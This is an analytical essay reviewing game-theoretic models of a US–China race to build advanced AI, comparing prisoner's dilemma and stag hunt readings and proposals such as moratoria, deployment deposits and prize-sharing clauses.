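The larger gap in Papenhausen's argument is that the estimates mostly come from people at companies, while a deal with China would be between governments. Papenhausen mentions that Xi Jinping, China's leader, referred to "loss of control" in a recent speech, but admits that the remark is hard for a layperson to interpret. We can't infer what value either government would give q from that remark or from any figure from Amodei or Musk.

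### When the two sides disagree about the danger

With experts this divided, two governments with different advisers could easily reach very different estimates. Suppose both think catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, but A puts q at 2% and B puts it at 20%. A's estimate is below the 10% crossover, so racing is its dominant strategy, while B's is above it, so B has the payoffs of a stag hunt.

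In the basic model, both sides race if B knows A's estimate. By its own estimate, B gets −18 from racing back and −26 from going slow. Both sides also race in the RAND model when two countries disagree about the shared cost.

If each AI can cause a catastrophe independently, B goes slow. It believes a catastrophe would be 36% likely if both raced, so racing against A is worth −32.4 to B, while going slow is worth −26. A then races alone, which is the outcome A likes best. B avoids adding to the danger, but it still estimates a 20% chance of catastrophe and is certain to lose the race if none occurs.

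So evidence about the danger matters most when it changes the estimate of the less worried side. If B became more worried, the outcome would stay the same in either version. A would prefer mutual restraint to racing alone only if its estimate rose above 10%. If the two governments shared their evidence and settled on the average of their estimates, 11%, both would be in a stag hunt. In the basic model, each would then go slow only if it thought the other was at least 90% likely to do the same. If the risks are independent, about 8% would be enough.

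## Leaders and laggards: from Armstrong's race to a moratorium game

Most of the models so far give both sides the same chance of building advanced AI first. In practice one side is usually ahead, and each side's position affects how much it can gain by taking risks. A developer with a large lead can be careful without losing it, while one that is slightly behind may be able to win only by skimping on safety.

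### Choosing how careful to be

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early formal model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins, so racing means choosing a lower safety level. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended; otherwise, there is a disaster.

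A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival builds a successful AI, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the other team could win with a level just below 0.2. That would give it nearly a 20% chance of success, whereas losing is worth nothing to it. To keep its lead, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.3, which makes the chance of disaster 70%. If enmity were only 0.5, the leader could choose 0.6. The laggard would then need a level of 0.3 to win, which is worth no more to it than letting the leader win. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided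 by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

In this model, disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy (enmity 1), so a team that expects to lose to one will accept almost any risk for a small chance of winning. Armstrong and colleagues mention enmity above 1, for teams that would rather have a disaster than see their rival win, but leave it out of the model. A government that hates the thought of losing but fears extinction ten times as much would have an enmity of only 0.1. With two teams and µ = 1, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.1 cuts the chance of disaster from 67% to about 10% when capabilities are public.

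### When it is dangerous to know where the rival stands

Armstrong and colleagues compare three cases: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows every team's. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas for some example values. A larger µ means skill matters more relative to skimping on safety.

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows |
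|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

More information makes the race more dangerous in the first two rows. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if that capability is low, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak. If capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close behind, even if both are very capable. In the last row, where both enmity and µ are low, public information is safer than private information, but having no information is still the safest.

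These results assume that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. A small lead makes winning more likely but doesn't guarantee it, and the size of this effect depends on a number called decisiveness. If the race isn't very decisive, cutting corners does little to improve a state's chance of winning, so states are more careful. Public information is then safer than private information, because a state that can see it is far behind has no reason to cut corners. In the paper's main example, with an enmity of 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is above about 6.

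Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the private case with the missile race of the 1950s. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly in response. When it learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Proof of how few missiles the Soviet Union had might have prevented some of this buildup. The launch of the satellite Sputnik, also in October 1957, had the opposite effect. It showed the Americans that they were narrowly behind, and they hurried to catch up. These cases show how the mechanism could work, but they don't test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to fit.

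### From a safety level to a moratorium

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, return to a choice between two moves. Two states each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause, which is what going slow means here. Their model has four main quantities:

- the capability gap Δ, the leader's advantage in such things as computing power and research progress, which is 0 if the two sides are equal;
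- the winner's advantage W, between 0 and 1, which is how much better it is to win safely than to lose safely;
- the uncertainty σ, which is low if the stronger side almost always wins and high if luck matters a great deal;
- the catastrophe cost C.

Without a catastrophe, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 1 − W. A catastrophe is worth −C to both sides. The winner's AI causes a catastrophe 15% of the time if the winner raced, and never if it paused. Racing also speeds a state up as much as an extra 0.15 of capability would. A state that races against an equally capable rival that pauses wins 82% of the time when σ = 0.1 and 68% of the time when σ = 0.2.

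A C above 1 produces preferences that the earlier model of Emery-Xu and colleagues could already express, although Roussel and colleagues present it as a departure. Only the relative distances between the payoffs for winning, losing and catastrophe affect a state's choice, so lowering enmity to W / (1 + C) in the earlier model expresses the same greater fear of catastrophe. Adding C only makes the model clearer, because a state can now have both a bitter enemy (W = 1) and a much greater fear of extinction. The more important change is that states must choose between two moves instead of adjusting their safety level by degrees.

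To find out when a state should pause, let p be its chance of winning if both sides make the same move, r its chance if it races alone, and g its chance if it goes slow alone.

Suppose first that the rival pauses. Racing raises a state's chance of winning from p to r, and each extra win is worth W. But 15% of a racer's wins turn into catastrophes, and each of those costs 1 + C, the distance from a safe win to a catastrophe. Pausing is better if

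0.15r(1 + C) > W(r − p).

Now suppose the rival races. Pausing lowers the state's chance of winning from p to g. Each win it gives up costs it only 0.85W, because 15% of those wins would have been catastrophes, and a catastrophe is equally bad whoever causes it. In return, the wins it keeps are free of the 15% risk. Pausing is better if

0.15g(1 + C) > 0.85W(p − g).

For equal sides with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, p is 50%, r is 82% and g is 18%. The first condition holds if C is above about 1.6, and the second if C is above about 8.9. The table shows the payoffs at three values of C.

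| C | R (both go slow) | T (race alone) | P (both race) | S (go slow alone) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.33 | −0.43 | Stag hunt |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Harmony game |

Between the two thresholds, a state needs less trust in its rival as C rises. When C is 2, it should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 79% likely to pause, but when C is 5, 20% is enough.

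Papenhausen's ratio compares both catastrophe and victory with the status quo, so it must be converted before it can be compared with C. The status quo here is a mutual pause, worth 0.5, so winning is 0.5 better than a pause and catastrophe is C + 0.5 worse. Papenhausen's "nine times as bad" therefore corresponds to C = 4, which makes the game a stag hunt.

### How a careful state can make racing a mistake

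A careful state can avert the catastrophe by winning, as in the version of the RAND model where only a racing country's AGI is dangerous. Racing is therefore dominated once C passes the second threshold, even though only the winner's AI matters.

With equal sides and σ = 0.1, the chance of catastrophe is 15% if both race. If one of them pauses instead, the racer wins only 82% of the time, so the chance of catastrophe falls to 12.3%. Pausing therefore reduces the risk by 2.7 percentage points, but it also lowers the pausing state's chance of a safe win from 42.5% to 18.2%, a loss of about 24 points. That loss is almost nine times the reduction in risk, so pausing is worthwhile only if a catastrophe is at least about nine times as bad as losing the prize.

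More luck makes restraint a better bargain. With σ = 0.2, the pausing state gives up only 10 points of victory and removes almost 5 points of risk. The thresholds for equal sides with W = 1 are:

| σ | Chance of winning if racing alone | Go slow if the rival does, when C is above | Go slow even if the rival races, when C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 2.2 | 53 |
| 0.1 | 82% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
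| 0.2 | 68% | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 57% | 0 | 0 |

As σ approaches zero, the first threshold rises only to about 2.3, while the second grows without limit. A careful state then has no chance against a racing rival of equal capability, so its restraint prevents nothing. The claim that fear of catastrophe can't stop a race already under way assumes this. When σ is large, and luck matters so much that a state racing alone wins only 57% of the time, racing isn't worth its 15% risk even if a catastrophe is no worse than losing.

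Roussel and colleagues describe σ partly as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But in their formulas one side always wins, so σ measures only uncertainty about which one. A government that doubts anyone can build superintelligence doesn't necessarily belong in the σ = 0.5 row, because it may still believe that the faster side would get it if it is possible.

A smaller advantage for the winner also favours restraint. With σ = 0.1, reducing W from 1 to 0.7 lowers one threshold from 1.6 to 0.8 and the other from 8.9 to 5.9.

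### A "pause" that can win the race

Roussel and colleagues describe a moratorium as a complete or temporary halt to development. Oddly, if both states in their game choose it, one of them still wins the race and builds superintelligence, with no risk of catastrophe. The move is closer to a careful development programme than to a moratorium.

If a pause really meant not building superintelligence, a state that paused while its rival raced would have no chance of winning. Then g would be zero and the second condition could never hold, so racing back would be the better choice however large C was. If both states paused, neither would win. A state that valued this status quo at 0.5, halfway between winning and losing, would still want to race against a pausing rival if C were below about 2.3. Above that, the game would be a stag hunt. The model therefore supports the claim that fear of catastrophe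 could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. For a true moratorium, it doesn't support the stronger claim that pausing could become the best choice whatever the rival does.

The model fits a temporary pause better, because a state might stop to work on safety and still finish first. But a long pause gives a racing rival more than a slight advantage. If racing were worth 0.3 of extra capability instead of 0.15, with the same 15% risk and σ = 0.1, the second threshold would rise from 8.9 to 53.

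The thresholds also depend on the assumption that a careful state's AI is perfectly safe. If its AI had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and racing still brought the same gain in speed, the thresholds would be about 2.7 and 13.8. A careful winner would then remove ten percentage points of risk instead of fifteen.

### When only the laggard races

Roussel and colleagues describe four outcomes, which they call worlds. In "Preemption" both states race, and in "Safe Harmony" both pause. "Trust" is a stag hunt, so it is stable for both to race or for both to pause. In "Subversion" the leader pauses and the laggard races. The table shows the values of C that produce each outcome when W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

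| Outcome | Equal sides | Leader ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Subversion | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Trust | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| Safe Harmony | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

With a lead of 0.2, the leader wins 88% of the time if both sides make the same move. It has little reason to race against a pausing laggard, whatever the value of C. If only the laggard races, the leader's chance of winning falls to 62%. Racing too restores that chance to 88%, raising the leader's chance of a safe victory by about 13 percentage points and the risk of catastrophe by about 9. When C is above 1.4, the added risk outweighs the gain, and pausing is the leader's dominant strategy.

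The laggard has more to gain from racing. It wins only 12% of the time if both pause but 38% if it races alone, and its chance of a safe win rises by 20 points. Racing alone adds only about 6 points of catastrophe risk, since the leader still wins most of the time, so the laggard does better by racing unless C is above 3.6. When C is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races, even though they fear catastrophe equally. The total risk of catastrophe is then below 6%, compared with 15% if the leader also raced.

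When C is below 1.4, only the laggard has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, but both sides race, as in the common knowledge prisoner's dilemma. When C is above 3.6, neither side needs much trust in the other. The leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard, knowing this, pauses too. (If the laggard expected the leader to race, it would race too unless C were above about 16.) A lead of more than about 0.13 can therefore remove the trust problem that equals face, provided that both sides fear catastrophe enough and agree about who is ahead.

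Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to have a healthy lead so that it would have room to slow down. In this model, a lead does make the leader more willing to pause, but it also makes the laggard less willing. At C = 2, equal sides could both pause if they trusted each other, but a laggard 0.2 behind would race regardless.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, an analysis by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, reaches a related conclusion with a different model, in which states can wait while they learn to use a technology more safely. If the rivalry is moderate or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard holds back from risky technology unless it catches up. If the rivalry is bitter and the laggard is fairly close behind, it gambles on the risky technology, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. In the game of Roussel and colleagues, by contrast, even a hopeless laggard races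 if C is below about 4. It does little harm, though, because a laggard that is 0.5 behind has less than a 3% chance of winning if it races alone, so it adds less than half a percentage point of risk.

The leader might also compensate the laggard for stopping. At C = 2, the laggard's racing lowers the leader's payoff by about 0.37 and raises the laggard's by only about 0.09. If the two could trade, compensation worth anything between those amounts would leave both better off than if the laggard alone raced. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models such a bargain. The laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. This can sometimes work without outside enforcement. The leader would have to offer something that doesn't also help the laggard build superintelligence, which may be hard with a technology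 as general as AI.

A laggard may also keep developing after it has lost. Roussel and colleagues assume that the race ends with the first superintelligence and leave later ones to future work. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that races are more dangerous when the loser's choices also affect safety. In the extension of Papenhausen's model, however, a dangerous second AI gave each side a stronger reason to hold back. The two calculations combine the risks differently. Emery-Xu and colleagues take a weighted average of the two states' safety levels, so when the loser's level counts for more, the winner's counts for less. Each state then has less influence over whether its own victory is safe, so it invests less in safety. In the extension of Papenhausen's model, the second AI's risk comes on top of the first AI's.

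### Where the 15% comes from

The thresholds depend heavily on the assumption that a racer's AI has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys. They acknowledge that median forecasts of extinction are often around 5%, but argue that other catastrophes are more likely. They cite the large share of AI researchers who put the danger at 10% or more, and an older survey in which respondents gave a 31% chance to bad or extremely bad outcomes.

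None of these figures implies 15%. A share of researchers isn't a probability of catastrophe, and a "bad" outcome needn't be a catastrophe. Grace and colleagues also report mean answers of between 14.4% and 19.4% to three questions about extinction or permanent disempowerment, which are a better match. But those questions cover future AI in general, including AI that careful developers build. The model's risk figure applies only to a racer's AI, and the model assumes that a careful developer's AI carries no risk.

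In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress raises the risk because policy and society have less time to adapt. But their estimates don't isolate how much risk one racing state would add.

Another difficulty is that the model uses the 15% as both the risk a racer takes and the speed it gains, because safety reduces speed by exactly as much as it reduces risk. Raising the estimate of danger therefore also makes racing more effective. The table compares the model's thresholds with those for a version in which the speed gain stays at 0.15 and only the risk changes. Both use equal sides, W = 1 and σ = 0.1, and each cell gives the first threshold and then the second.

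| Chance that a racer's AI causes a catastrophe | Speed gain rises with the risk | Speed gain stays at 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 and 5.2 | 6.8 and 32 |
| 15% | 1.6 and 8.9 | 1.6 and 8.9 |
| 30% | 0.6 and 21 | 0.3 and 3.1 |

In the model as published, a more dangerous AI makes a state less willing to race against a pausing rival but more willing to race against a racing one. Once the two roles are separate, greater danger makes it less willing to race in both cases. The published version is more realistic if skipping more tests saves more time, because risk and speed then rise together. Separating the roles is more realistic if superintelligence turns out to be harder to control than people thought, since that raises the risk without making anyone faster.

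### Is fear of catastrophe growing?

Roussel and colleagues argue that a stable moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see the danger as serious. They point to the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which attracted more than 30,000 signatures, and to a statement on extinction risk that the heads of leading laboratories signed two months later. They also cite opinion polls, the Biden administration's executive order on AI safety, and the international summits and safety institutes that followed.

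Most of this evidence is from 2023 and 2024, and Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. A series of events also doesn't show how much any government would give up to avoid a catastrophe, or whether people who became more worried about extinction now think it is more likely or think it would be worse. Only the second would be a change in C. People have presumably always thought that extinction would be terrible, so most of the change is probably in how likely they think it is.

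The evidence doesn't show a rise among researchers. In both 2022 and 2023, Grace and colleagues asked them about the long-run effects of AI that can outperform people at every task. The average probability that researchers gave an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave it at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. Answers to the questions specifically about extinction barely changed.

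Americans have become more worried about AI, but not steadily. In April 2023, 46% of adults told YouGov that they were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* put the figure at 36% by the end of 2024, and YouGov found that it rose again after March 2025. In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, although its question was different. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) used a broader measure and found that 52% of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, the same share as in 2023.

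The increase is also uneven. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* puts concern at 61% among liberals, up from 42% in 2023, and at 44% among conservatives, down from 45%. A Republican administration may therefore feel little of this pressure from its own voters. Worry also does not necessarily lead to support for a moratorium. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a September 2026 poll, found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

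The researchers concede part of this in *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from KU Leuven's Chair Ethics and AI based on the paper. They write that investment and competitive rhetoric suggest the major powers still think they gain more than they lose by racing. They claim only that perceptions are moving in the right direction.

All of the polls are American, but the model depends on the preferences of both states. A commenter on the essay argues that the race is mostly an American idea, and that China cares more about spreading cheap models through its economy than about reaching superintelligence first. If that is right, the two sides differ in W. If they are equally capable, σ is 0.1, and W is 1 for the United States but only 0.3 for China, then China would pause whatever the United States did once C was above about 2. The United States would still have the payoffs of a stag hunt at that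 level, but it would pause too if it knew China's preferences. If W were 1 for both sides, C would have to be above 8.9 for a mutual pause to be the only stable outcome. Better evidence about how much China values winning could therefore matter as much as better evidence about the danger.

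## The argument that a shared catastrophe deters no one

In Roussel and colleagues' game, a state that fears catastrophe enough will pause. Tan, a finance researcher, argues that once rivals are racing to deploy AGI, fear of a shared catastrophe, however terrible, deters neither of them. Tan published the first version of the argument, *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025), in December 2025 and revised it in May 2026. Racing here means deploying an AGI now, before safety research is finished, and going slow means holding it back.

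### Leading and following

Two players, such as the United States and China, can each deploy an AGI, and the game ends when one of them does. That player is the leader and the other is the follower. Their payoffs depend on five quantities:

- V, the value of a safe AGI;
- S, the follower's share of that value (not the sucker's payoff, for which earlier sections used the same letter);
- π, the probability that the AGI is safe, which rises with the time spent on safety research;
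- D, the catastrophe cost, which each player bears if the AGI is not safe;
- I, the leader's cost of deploying it.

The leader's expected payoff is

(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the follower's is

SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both payoffs because an uncontrolled AGI would ruin the follower as well. It therefore cancels when a player compares leading with following, much as the shared cost does in the RAND table once the rival races. Leading is better if (1 − 2S)πV > I, which means that

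V > I / ((1 − 2S)π).

Tan calls the right side the preemption threshold. It doesn't contain D, so a player who expects its rival to deploy will try to deploy first at the same value of V whether a catastrophe would be mild or fatal.

D does affect whether deployment is worthwhile in itself. The leader's payoff is above zero only if

V > (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π).

Between this break-even threshold and the preemption threshold, a player expects to lose by deploying but to lose more by letting its rival deploy. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". Kapelko (2026) derives in a published reply, *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, that the range exists whenever D > IS / ((1 − 2S)(1 − π)). If the follower gets nothing, any danger is enough for the range to exist. Tan's paper prints a different condition, which depends on V and doesn't follow from the two thresholds.

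Suppose that S = 0, π = 50%, I = 1 and D = 100. The preemption threshold is 2 and the break-even threshold is 102. If the AGI is worth 50, leading yields 25 − 50 − 1 = −26 and following yields −50, so a player who expects its rival to deploy will deploy first, despite even odds of catastrophe. If D were 1,000, the break-even threshold would rise to 1,002 and the preemption threshold would still be 2, so the range between them widens as the danger grows, as Tan says. The players deploy at the same values as before, but they expect a loss at more of those values.

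*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) had already made an informal version of this argument, warning that rivals may risk extinction to avoid individual defeat, as the nuclear powers did in the Cold War. But in Tan's example, the follower wants to deploy first even though a catastrophe is worse for it than defeat. It loses 100 in a catastrophe, and only misses the prize if its rival deploys a safe AGI first.

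### If the rival would wait

Tan's comparison leaves out the case in which neither player deploys, which is worth 0 to both. When the value is 50, this outcome is better than leading or following, so a player that is sure its rival will wait should wait too.

To put this in a table, we need a payoff for when both players try to deploy at once. We assume each is then equally likely to be the leader, which gives an average payoff of −38. The table shows how one player's payoffs change with D when the other numbers stay the same.

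| D | Both wait | Deploy alone | Both deploy | Wait alone | Game | Belief threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 14 | 2 | −10 | Deadlock | None |
| 40 | 0 | 4 | −8 | −20 | Prisoner's dilemma | None |
| 60 | 0 | −6 | −18 | −30 | Stag hunt | 67% |
| 100 | 0 | −26 | −38 | −50 | Stag hunt | 32% |
| 1,000 | 0 | −476 | −488 | −500 | Stag hunt | 2% |

If the rival deploys, deploying too is better by 12 in every row. The catastrophe cost, D, cancels in this case, as Tan says, so no catastrophe is bad enough to make racing a dominated strategy. But D doesn't cancel if the rival waits. When D is above 48, the game is a stag hunt, and as D rises, a player can be less confident that its rival will wait and still do better by waiting. At D = 100, a player should wait if it thinks its rival is at least 32% likely to wait.

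Tan's own discussion of monitoring supports this reading. If reliable inspections show that a rival is a long way from being able to deploy, Tan expects the leader to hold back until V passes the break-even threshold. That threshold rises with D, so fear of catastrophe does restrain a player who isn't worried about being overtaken.

The cancellation also requires the AGI to be equally dangerous whoever deploys it. If a player thinks its own AGI is 50% likely to be safe and its rival's is 80% likely to be safe, following is worth −20 and leading is still worth −26, so the player would rather let the rival go first. Tan considers only the opposite belief, that the player's own AGI is safer, which underlies the argument that the more careful developer should lead. Tan finds that a larger D then makes the player deploy even sooner.

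### Before the race and during it

Tan objects that the stag hunt in the RAND model describes a choice made before the race begins, and the same objection applies to this table. In Tan's game, each player assumes the other is accelerating. Under that assumption the two can no longer both wait, so the right comparison is between leading and following.

Whether the assumption is reasonable depends partly on what the players expect to happen later. Suppose V is rising steadily and both players know that it will eventually pass 102. Deploying will then be worthwhile even if the rival would have waited. Each player would therefore prefer to deploy slightly earlier, at 101, where leading yields −0.5 and following yields −50. But if both can foresee that, each would prefer to deploy at 100, and so on down to 2, where leading and following both yield −50. Economists call this a preemption game. The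 players end up with −50 each, although both would have preferred to wait.

This argument is stronger than the cancellation alone because it explains why a player should expect its rival to deploy. It applies even if V stops rising, as long as safety research keeps progressing. At a value of 50, deploying alone becomes worthwhile once π passes about 67%, and the prospect of reaching that point could set off the same rush. Tan describes a similar "breakout" instability, in which a player that sees its rival nearing a viable AGI deploys an unsafe one first.

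The rush doesn't begin if both players expect deployment to remain a losing bet, or if they have agreed how to share a safe AGI when it arrives. It also requires that a player can deploy before its rival can react. As Kapelko points out, Tan's thresholds compare the payoffs at a single moment, so they leave out what a player might gain by waiting for safety to improve. Tan leaves this to future research.

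Tan points out that the United States and China sped up AI development in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of extinction. This doesn't settle whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, because players in a stag hunt also race when they distrust each other. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) describes another episode that fits both models. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause when safety measures fell behind, and its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, explained that holding back alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals continued. In both models, a player whose rivals race does better by racing too.

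More useful evidence would show how developers behave when they have good reason to think others are waiting. If a leading developer held back a finished system and its rivals then slowed down, Tan's assumption would look wrong. If the rivals used the delay to overtake it, or kept working in secret, the assumption would look much more plausible. Models also differ on how rivals would respond. According to an article from the Harris School of Public Policy, firms in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also race at an expected loss, but a firm that credibly commits to more safety should lead its competitors to slow down.

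It also matters whether deployment is one irreversible step. A company that releases its systems gradually gives rivals time to respond and regulators time to intervene. If one release could settle the contest for good, neither would have that time.

### The contrast with nuclear deterrence

During the Cold War, the threat of mutual destruction seems to have helped prevent nuclear war. Tan argues that the same logic won't restrain an AI race. A country that strikes first with nuclear weapons has to fear retaliation, but a country that deploys a safe AGI first would dominate its rival so completely that the rival couldn't retaliate. If the AGI isn't safe, both countries suffer, whichever deployed it. *Nuclear fallacy*, a Lowy Institute article that presents this argument to a policy audience, calls mutually assured destruction "merely a baseline condition" of the race.

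Tan's formula for the nuclear case gives the value of victory at which a first strike becomes worthwhile:

(I + (1 − π)D) / π.

Here π is the probability that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be used. With the earlier numbers, the threshold is 102. If better-protected missiles reduce π to 10%, the threshold rises to 910. A larger D also raises it, so the size of the disaster does deter a nuclear power.

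But this formula is the same as Tan's break-even threshold for AGI when the follower gets nothing. Tan reaches different conclusions about the two cases because he compares a nuclear strike with peace, worth 0, but compares AGI deployment with a world in which the rival has deployed, worth −50. A nuclear power convinced that its enemy was about to strike wouldn't compare striking with peace either. If an AGI developer expected its rival to wait, D would deter it just as it deters the nuclear power in Tan's comparison.

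A nuclear power can deter an attack by protecting the missiles it would retaliate with. A country without AGI has no such threat to keep its rival waiting, so it depends on the rival's own view of the danger. Suppose the rival thinks its AGI is 90% likely to be safe, and the other numbers are unchanged. It expects to gain 34 by deploying alone, and will do so even if everyone else puts that chance of safety at 50%.

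*The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, draws the opposite conclusion from the nuclear comparison. It argues that a warhead mainly harms the enemy, and the danger to its builder comes from the enemy's response. An uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten its builder directly, so the builder has a reason to hold back even if nobody can retaliate. This is right when a country's rival is waiting, but when the rival is about to deploy, holding back doesn't remove the danger, and Tan's argument applies.

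The threats of sabotage described earlier might restore a kind of deterrence, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect this to be temporary because better hardware and algorithms keep changing what must be deterred. They also worry that an order to stand down won't reach everyone, a known danger with nuclear weapons. Deterrence addresses deliberate attacks, but much of the danger from AGI is that its developer would lose control of it by accident.

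### Making the leader pay

D cancels because both players bear it, so Tan proposes a penalty that only the leader bears. A regulator would require a developer to put up money before deploying an AGI, through a catastrophe bond or an escrow account. A fine after the event would be useless in the worst case, because nobody would be left to collect it. A developer that deployed without an independent safety certificate would lose the money even if nothing went wrong.

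In the equations, the leader loses this deposit only if its AGI is unsafe. Tan finds that, when the follower gets nothing, the deposit should be 2D, because the two players together lose 2D in a catastrophe. In the example, a deposit of 200 raises the preemption threshold from 2 to 202, which is the value at which deployment is worthwhile for the two players together. Tan concedes that nobody could post a deposit of twice the damage from global ruin and suggests that smaller deposits would still help.

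Deposits could help more than Tan's rule implies. The deposit needed to stop a player from rushing depends on how much the player gains by leading, not on D. If the AGI is worth 50, leading is better than following by 24. A deposit of 48 with a 50% chance of losing it cancels that gain. If the developer loses its deposit for any uncertified deployment, as in Tan's description, 24 is enough. The scheme fails when the AGI is worth too much. At a value of 1,000, Tan's equation requires a deposit of 998, and a country that expected lasting supremacy might willingly give up any sum it could raise.

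Kapelko's main objection is that someone has to force the players to pay, and no authority can force the great powers to. The proposed alternative is a voluntary broker that helps AI laboratories share data and computing power and spends its fees on safety research. Better safety narrows the loss-making range, but safety would have to improve a lot to eliminate it. If the follower gets a quarter of the prize and the other numbers stay the same, the range disappears only when the chance of catastrophe falls to 0.5%. If the follower gets nothing, it disappears only when the AGI is perfectly safe. Kapelko also shows that if too much of the research makes AI more capable as well as safer, expanding the scheme won't make it work.

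Qi compares remedies in a different game, in which two companies decide when to release a model and the harm falls on the public. A tax equal to the harm isn't enough there, because each company still wants to release first. A minimum safety standard can work, since a company that hasn't met it gains nothing by hurrying. A compulsory waiting period makes matters worse if companies have to stop improving a model when they submit it. Companies that would have released after ten months, for instance, respond to a three-month wait by submitting after seven, so they release a less safe model at the same time as before.

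### Sharing the prize

Tan's other remedy is to reduce how much a player loses by following. Under a "windfall clause", the winner promises in advance to share the profits of a safe AGI. If both players received half, neither would gain by leading. The next table shows the effect of smaller shares in the example.

| Follower's share | Players rush to deploy above | Leader breaks even above |
|---|---|---|
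| 0% | 2 | 102 |
| 25% | 4 | 136 |
| 45% | 20 | 185 |
| 49.5% | 202 | 202 |

The loss-making range closes only when the prize is split almost equally. Giving the follower a quarter widens it, because the leader keeps less and needs a more valuable AGI to break even. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner of an AGI race could dominate everyone else. If they are right, the follower would get some share without a treaty, but with these numbers a modest share wouldn't stop the rush. This is partly because deploying costs only 1 in the example. If it cost 10, a quarter share would raise the preemption threshold from 20 to 40.

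A windfall clause also has to bind the winner after it has won. If AGI makes the winner as dominant as Tan assumes, the loser would have no way to collect. Sharing the leader's discoveries with the laggard during the race, as in *The IAEA Solution*, avoids some of this problem because the laggard receives part of the benefit before anyone wins.

Tan recommends combining the two remedies with monitoring. Monitoring would keep the players calm while neither is close to AGI, and a shared prize would weaken the temptation to rush at the end. Each side also has the most to gain by backing out near the end, so they would have to settle the terms much earlier.

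### Whether a smaller disaster would slow the race

Tan predicts that a limited AI disaster, or "warning shot", won't slow the race unless it leads governments to change the payoffs, for example by introducing liability or prize-sharing. The disaster might convince both players that D is larger than they thought, but the preemption threshold doesn't depend on D. Some people instead expect such a disaster to frighten governments into cooperating, much as the Chernobyl accident changed attitudes to nuclear power.

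A disaster could also lower the players' estimate of π, the probability that AGI is safe, and so raise the preemption threshold. If their estimate fell from 50% to 25%, the threshold would rise from 2 to 4. That wouldn't deter players who stood to win 50, so Tan's prediction would still hold as long as each expected the other to deploy.

If they are unsure about each other, a warning shot can have a much larger effect. In the stag hunt with D = 100, a player had to think its rival at least 32% likely to wait before waiting itself. That threshold falls to 14% if D doubles, or to 8% if D stays at 100 and π falls to 25%. If both sides witnessed a disaster, each would also know that the other has reason to be afraid.

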